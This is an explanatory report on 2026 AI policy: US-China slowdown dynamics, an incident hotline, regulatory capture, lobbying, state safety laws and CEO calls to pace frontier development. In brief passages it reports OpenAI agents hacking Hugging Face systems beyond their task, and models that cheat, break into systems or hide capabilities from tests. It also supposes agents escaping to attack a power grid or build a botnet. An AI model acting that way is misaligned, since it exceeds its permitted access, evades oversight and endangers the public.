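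Chinese copying of American models should make a slowdown easier. If Chinese developers learn a lot from those models, they will learn less when American companies release better ones less often. Suppose American developers have a six-month lead and slow to half speed. If Chinese developers kept their normal speed, they would catch up in 12 months. If they slowed to three-quarters speed, catching up would take 24 months, and American development would by then be 12 months behind its old schedule. Tighter chip controls that slowed China by the same amount would have the same effect.

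*America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might therefore work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much sooner. It describes this as speculation and calls for measurements of how much each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown. Until those measurements exist, counting on the extra months would be risky.

Open weights limit how much an American slowdown can reduce misuse. Once Moonshot publishes a model, anyone can copy it, change it and run it without Moonshot's safeguards, and nobody can take it back. An American company that holds back a model for safety may gain only a few months before an open-weight model can do similar things. Those months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws that attackers would have used the model to exploit.

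Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept any deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling and to give it up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. The threat works only if China expects relief in return for signing. If the controls would continue either way, China has less to gain from slowing down.

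### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The two governments talk about AI differently. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire AGI. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). By contrast, Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

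Chinese state policy gives this view some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focused on putting AI into factories, services and government, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A government can pursue that aim with good, cheap models, without having the world's best one. At his September 2026 summit with Trump, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China also signed the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic risks.

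China has regulated chatbots for longer than the United States has. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering services that could influence public opinion. Much of their purpose is political control over what chatbots say. The rules exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public in China, so they do little to restrict a developer that uses AI to improve AI inside its own data centres.

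Some Chinese developers want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States keep racing to build stronger models while expressing concerns about them. Wu doesn't speak for the Chinese state, but companies also do most of the AI development in the United States, so the lack of a Chinese government crash programme isn't strong evidence that China will go slowly.

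Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was willing to give up some capability for safety. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. For an open-weight model, this makes more sense than adding a filter, which users can easily remove. But the new model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%.

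People in China have reasons to doubt American warnings too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, only days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentioned reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese official who reads both could easily see the company's call for a slowdown as part of American strategy.

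If American companies stopped developing AI, Chinese developers would overtake them even at an ordinary commercial pace, so the argument that the United States would lose its lead doesn't depend on China racing. China's aims matter more to whether an agreement is possible. A government that mainly wants AI for its factories would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, and much less than one that expects to win a race to build it.

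### The incident hotline

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the summit, US and Chinese officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Center for American Progress had urged the two sides to go further, by discussing the risk of losing control of AI models and starting to work out how to moderate the speed of development.

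The governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

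The announcement doesn't require anyone to slow down or let inspectors in, but the channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident and share what it knew about stopping them. Without a trusted way to do that, Beijing might treat the attack as an act of war.

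The Cold War gives some reason to hope that rivals can agree to limit dangerous technology, though it may take years. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first agreement limiting long-range missiles until 1972.

### What an agreement could limit, and who would check

The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side, and each country used satellites to count the other's. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Inspectors could count some of what goes into AI, since large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But limiting only what is easy to count can leave a way around the limit. The 1972 agreement didn't limit warheads, and both sides then put more of them on each missile. If governments capped chips or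 large training runs, developers could likewise put more effort into better algorithms.

The possible agreements differ a lot in how much each side would have to reveal.

| Possible limit | What the other side would need to check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launches | How each military makes launch decisions | Neither side will open its command systems to inspectors |
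| Common safety tests before release | The model and its test results | A capable model may hide what it can do |
| A cap on large training runs | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | How much research AI does inside each developer | Inspectors would see trade secrets |

The two countries have already started on the first. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule, because automatic launch might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system for this reason. Banning one use also does nothing to slow the development of general-purpose models.

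Amodei wants American law to include a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement. Extending the limit to China would require monitoring how companies do their research, since a company can speed up its research without buying new chips. For American companies, his plan relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could in principle do this in both countries, but neither government is likely to let the other's experts work inside its leading developers.

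An international body might be more acceptable. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a United Nations process with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards. This would make the rules more legitimate, though the United States and China would still have to let inspectors in.

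*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, providing the full text of a treaty to delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. It admits that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that racing would be worse.

The country in the lead can accept imperfect checks on an agreement to slow down. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries agree to go at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors discover this after four months, the United States has lost two months of its lead and can speed up again while still ahead. If the United States cheated for four months instead, China would end up eight months behind and might never catch up. China therefore needs more reliable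 checks than the United States does, and most of what its inspectors would have to see is inside American companies.

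## Have AI companies captured the people meant to regulate them?

American governments can regulate American developers without China's agreement, and most adults tell pollsters they would welcome a slowdown. Yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting AI development, and the strictest state laws required little more than safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. A common explanation is regulatory capture, and AI companies have spent heavily on politics and probably helped to weaken or delay several rules. But they have also lost important fights, including two attempts to get Congress to override state AI laws.

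People use "capture" for two nearly opposite complaints. The first is that companies get governments to weaken, delay or drop rules. The second is that leading companies ask for strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The remedy for the first is tougher regulation and for the second lighter regulation, so it matters which complaint fits a particular law.

### A test for capture

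The complaint about shutting out rivals goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want things only a government can give, such as limits on newcomers. He found, for example, that American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

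Firms often win fights over regulation because they care more about them than anyone else does. Suppose a rule is worth a total of $1 billion to five companies but costs 340 million Americans a total of $2 billion. Each company gains an average of $200 million, while each person loses about $6. The companies will hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write to Congress over $6. The same imbalance helps an industry block a rule that would protect the public. If AI could kill people, each person has much more than $6 at stake, but few people feel a small chance of disaster as a personal loss.

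Industries like some rules that are also good for everyone else, so an industry's approval doesn't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute.
2. That policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
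3. That the industry meant this to happen, and that its actions plausibly caused it.

For example, a town that stops inspecting restaurants after the owners complain has been captured only if the inspections were protecting diners and the town wouldn't have cut them anyway to save money. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for when an industry weakens rules instead of using them against rivals.

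*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one". *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists routes subtler than bribery, including campaign money, professional networks that industry and regulators share, and regulators' reliance on the industry for information. In the case of AI, that reliance is probably the biggest problem. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, officials who know they don't understand the technology ask people who do for help, and many of those people work for companies with a stake in the answer.

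### What interviews and news reports can show

The two main studies of capture in AI policy mostly describe how companies try to influence officials. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy and counts the interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence.

| Channel | Roughly what it means | Interviews (of 17) |
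|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
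| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities, and less about barriers to smaller rivals. The counts help identify which channels of influence to investigate, but the order means little towards the bottom, where information management and media capture differ by only two people. Interviews also can't show how often any of these channels changed a decision, and the seventeen experts' views might not be independent, since they could all have read the same articles.

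In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for examples of 27 mechanisms of capture, which they had compiled from earlier research and press reports. The articles came from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

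These categories are broader than Carpenter and Moss's test. Someone who says a rule would stifle innovation may believe it, and in some cases may be right. A company that breaks a copyright law hasn't necessarily influenced the people who write or enforce it. News articles also depend on what journalists notice and find interesting, and counting attempts doesn't show how many succeeded. The sample includes the negotiations over the AI Act, which produced a law covering general-purpose models despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the research team said it "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens losing their say, although it thought the attempts hinted at such a loss.

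### Lobbyists and former officials

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts AI-related payments to Washington lobbyists at almost $130 million in 2025. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues by February 2026.

Older technology companies still spend the most. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) found that 11 large companies and their trade associations spent $41 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. Six of those companies together had 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

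The newer companies are increasing their lobbying spending faster. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

These totals don't show what the companies asked for, because American disclosure forms list topics and bills but don't require a company to say which side it took or how much it spent on each. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. Some of that money supported stricter rules, but it is counted in the same total as money spent opposing them.

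The sums are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about one dollar in every 6,000 of its second-quarter revenue on lobbying. If a rule might delay a model worth billions, a company could spend many times as much fighting it and still save money. Companies may spend so little because they don't need to spend more to get their way, or because they don't expect more money to help.

Companies also hire people who have worked in government. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against the practice, identified more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who had joined the AI industry, 22 of them at OpenAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports similar hiring from the Trump side, including Meta's choice of a former Trump adviser as president and vice chairman.

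This could lead to capture in two ways. Officials might go easy on a company they hope to work for, or a former official might get a company meetings and favours that others can't. The Revolving Door Project's count doesn't distinguish either of these from an ordinary job change, and nearly all of Biden's political appointees needed new jobs in January 2025. Governments also gain when people who understand AI move the other way. A more informative study would compare the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues who didn't.

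### The 2026 elections

AI companies and investors put much more money into the midterms, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The two main networks were on opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit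 in the network on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Amodei personally gave $1 million.

The table uses Sataua's figures for five races.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
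| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

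Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future could present his defeat as a warning to other legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. He told the two sides, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported. Bores lost despite money from the safety side that Fortune put at $19 million with other groups included, more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

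Both networks could still claim impressive records. By July, Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates in completed primaries, and 25 of them had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. But a group can get a high win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. If it supports 80 certain winners and 20 candidates with even chances, about 90 of the 100 should win even if its money has no effect.

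The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which the AI networks copied, show the same pattern. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the largest crypto network won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Most of the rest went to primaries, including $21.3 million spent on Bores. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Graham's opponent mocked the industry's support with the nickname "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

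Groups that favour AI also spent more on the party that lost the 2026 midterms. Rouhandeh (2026) counted $18.5 million from them for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats by late October in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress.

Election spending can still affect lawmakers who are never targeted, if they avoid the subject of AI regulation for fear of becoming targets. Election results wouldn't show that effect. But super PACs can't explain much of what governments did before 2026. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, almost a year after California's governor vetoed the most ambitious American AI safety bill so far.

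### One veto, one federal order and one delay

That bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or similar harm, and let the state sue violators. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

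There is a good argument that the public interest required something like SB 1047, since the threat of a lawsuit would make developers take more account of the harm they could do to others. Newsom objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection later gained some support, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the bill's initial threshold. However, the bill would have let a state agency change that threshold from 2027, and a bill's failure to cover some dangerous models is usually a reason to broaden it rather than reject it.

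Policy then moved in the direction most of the industry wanted. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors had opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. It is harder to show that the companies caused the veto. Some prominent academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might want to protect that industry without being lobbied. The veto is consistent with corrosive capture, but the public record doesn't establish that capture occurred.

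The argument that AI companies have captured policymakers is stronger for federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. One national standard could serve the public well if it were strict enough, and it would save companies from following 50 different sets of rules. But the version that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without replacing them with any federal safety rules. That is hard to describe as in the public interest unless one thinks AI needs almost no regulation.

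The companies' intentions are also fairly clear. OpenAI wrote to the Trump administration in support of preemption, according to the Revolving Door Project. The campaign group Tech Oversight says Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have also pushed for it. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee. But Anthropic publicly opposed the ten-year ban.

The attempt to block state AI laws mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill, and supporters couldn't get a new version into the annual defence bill that winter. In December, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. The order can't cancel a state law, so the agencies have to win in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Lobbying may have had less to do with the order than it appears,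 because Trump had already revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in his first days back in office.

The EU has given companies more time to comply with part of its AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

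Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues point out that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, went from calling for "simplification" to openly calling for deregulation that October. So policy did move in the direction companies had asked for. But the technical standards for companies to follow were also late, which would have been a problem even without lobbying. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so it didn't loosen every rule.

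The European delay also explains little about the speed of frontier AI. The Act's separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models began in August 2025. Postponing the rules for hiring software mostly affects job applicants.

### The laws that passed

California, New York and Illinois probably would not have passed AI safety laws if AI companies controlled their governments. But the three laws are weaker than SB 1047 in important ways.

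| Law | Status | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut models down, don't release unreasonably dangerous ones | Yearly |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
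| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Yearly, from 2028 |

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended transparency and ways to check companies' claims, and SB 53 largely followed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked California to let companies comply by joining federal or European schemes. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

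New York's law changed more. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and brought the text much closer to California's. Technology companies had lobbied against the stricter version. Hochul's office said the aim was a common standard for the two states, which is a legitimate reason to use similar text but doesn't explain why New York needed to accept California's weaker version.

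The final law looks like a plausible case of weak capture, since it still helps the public but requires less of companies than the bill the legislature had voted for. To be sure, we would need to know whether Hochul would have accepted the original bill if the industry hadn't opposed it.

Illinois fits this pattern less well. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California had rejected audits twice, by veto and in the drafting of SB 53, but Illinois adopted them in July 2026, when AI companies were spending record amounts on lobbying.

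The laws also provide little evidence that big companies are using regulation to shut out small ones. Strict rules can protect the largest companies because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million, and only about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. But the main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups below that threshold are exempt from them. For a company just above it, the same cost would be almost 2% of revenue, which is still a heavier burden than Anthropic's.

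None of the three laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. Disclosure could slow development indirectly if it revealed something that frightened customers or voters. But even if lobbyists had never weakened these laws, American developers could have kept training stronger models as long as they followed their safety plans and didn't release anything unreasonably dangerous.

### Is the call for a slower pace a bid for capture?

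The charge that safety advocates want to shut out competitors is older than the 2026 calls for pacing. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, but Congress never created one. Licensing is the kind of barrier that worried Stigler, because existing companies help decide what newcomers must do. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats executives' testimony to Congress as a possible route to capture because it offered "industry-friendly interpretations of AI risks".

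David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump official, made the charge again in September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and others endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Some members of Congress shared the suspicion. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

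Anthropic had answered a similar accusation from Sacks in October 2025. Amodei wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He was correct about SB 53. His point about customers is weaker, because most start-ups that buy Claude don't train frontier models. Anthropic could want them to do well and still want to keep new competitors out.

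Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity because, in an assurance game, even a sincere company might refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a sincere company would accept the dare 20% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company was sincere should then lower that estimate to about 46% if it refuses, or raise it to 80% if it accepts.

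The answer is clearer under Carpenter and Moss's test. The companies may have wanted to capture policy, but they hadn't done so by early December. There is a reasonable case that pacing serves the public, given the size of the possible harm. Policy had also changed little. The White House had obtained voluntary safety principles from several developers, but no law required anyone to slow down.

If Congress writes a pacing law, whom it helps will depend largely on the details. Suppose one developer has 100 units of computing power and another has 10. A law that let each of them grow by 50% a year would keep the larger one ten times ahead indefinitely. A law that capped everyone at 150 units would restrain the leader and let the smaller company catch up. The leading companies' support for the first law would deserve much more suspicion than their support for the second.

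A company can also weaken regulation by supporting it. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose, such as the pause and ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. Legislators who have just passed a mild law often lose interest in passing a strict one. This version of the capture charge is better than Sacks's because it doesn't require the companies to be lying about the danger. They could sincerely want some regulation and still want to choose which kind.

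A rule can be good even if some of its supporters have selfish motives. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. Whether the bans were a good idea didn't depend on what the bootleggers wanted. If a limit on the pace of AI development would prevent a catastrophe, it would do so even if Anthropic also made money from it.

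### Other reasons officials might agree with companies

Officials can reach the same conclusion as an industry without being captured by it. Some oppose most regulation on principle. Others want the jobs, tax revenue and military advantages they expect from AI, as French officials did once they had Mistral to protect. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* observes that recent changes in American policy matched the interests of the companies that spent the most. The same pattern would appear if companies gave money to politicians who already agreed with them.

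The most useful cases are those where a politician's other beliefs conflict with a company's interests, as with the sale of advanced chips to China. Many Republicans wanted to keep the best American chips from Chinese developers, while Nvidia wanted to sell them. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's influence is a plausible explanation, but the government's share also gave Trump a reason to agree, and some officials argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

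The government has also acted against AI companies. In February 2026 it banned federal use of Anthropic's tools after a dispute over ethical limits on their use, according to the Revolving Door Project. Altman then announced a deal for the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models in classified systems. A critic could see this as a sign that OpenAI had more influence. But it is hard to say that the AI industry as a whole had captured the government when the government was punishing one of the industry's leading companies.

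Persuasion is the hardest alternative to separate from capture, because an outside observer sees the same vote in both cases. Suppose a company tells a senator that a safety rule would delay American developers by six months, and the senator votes against it. This is ordinary lawmaking if the claim is true and the senator weighed it fairly. But if the company exaggerated and the senator had no way to check, the company has steered policy through its control of information, even if the senator acted in good faith.

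The difference depends on whether officials can get good information from anyone outside the AI companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and AI research funding that doesn't come from the industry. The audits in Illinois could also help, but they don't start until 2028.

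## What happened in 2026 when leading developers called for a slower pace?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) said publicly that AI should develop more slowly. By 6 December, no law or joint agreement limited the pace of development. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, and Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of their work, mostly by weeks.

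### From a staff statement to the heads of the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

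Senior signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. But the signers asked for much less than those of the 2023 letter, who had wanted an immediate halt to training. The employees wanted the option to slow down later, which required no immediate change from their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to go further and start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

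Two events then made the subject more urgent. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, attacking systems unrelated to their task, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Coxon's parting message as a dire warning about the threat AI poses to humanity.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz reports that Musk quoted it an hour later and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

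The four took only nine hours to agree, probably because agreeing committed them to so little. None of them said how much slower AI should develop or when the slowdown should begin. Altman did promise to match the one measure that Anthropic was adopting immediately.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. The plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

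1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer admits a team of outside assessors, who check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This needs other companies to take part and, for some limits, government support.
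3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to agree on.

The first step was the only one that bound Anthropic alone, and it doesn't slow anything down by itself. According to ABC News, evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators could make a later slowdown possible by letting each developer find out whether its rivals were keeping their promises, but on 12 September there was no promised slowdown to check.

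Amodei thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because safety researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had models that did cheat and break into systems, so they could study how this happened and test ways to prevent it.

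The danger also seemed closer. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the ones in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This was his personal estimate, and the essay's opening doesn't base it on a model or an experiment.

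The argument about 2023 applies better to alignment research than to policy. People didn't need advanced models to work out how to verify a slowdown, train evaluators or decide what competitors could legally agree to. If they had done this work in 2023, the July signers would have had less to ask for. But the work didn't require a pause either, so the point is mostly a criticism of how governments and companies used the next three years.

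### How Washington responded

Reporters asked Trump about the call for a slowdown the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he allowed for some guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no specifics about possible rules.

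David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted developers to be disciplined by product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue the company responsible, rather than by government approval. Liability could make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, but, like other ways of making companies pay for harm, it would do little to deter a catastrophe.

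Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", accusing the companies of wanting to keep out competitors.

Bernie Sanders made the strictest proposal in Congress. Since early September, before Amodei's essay appeared, he had been pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Amodei wanted development of the most advanced AI to continue, but more slowly. With the midterms 51 days away, other members urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that it could act on AI.

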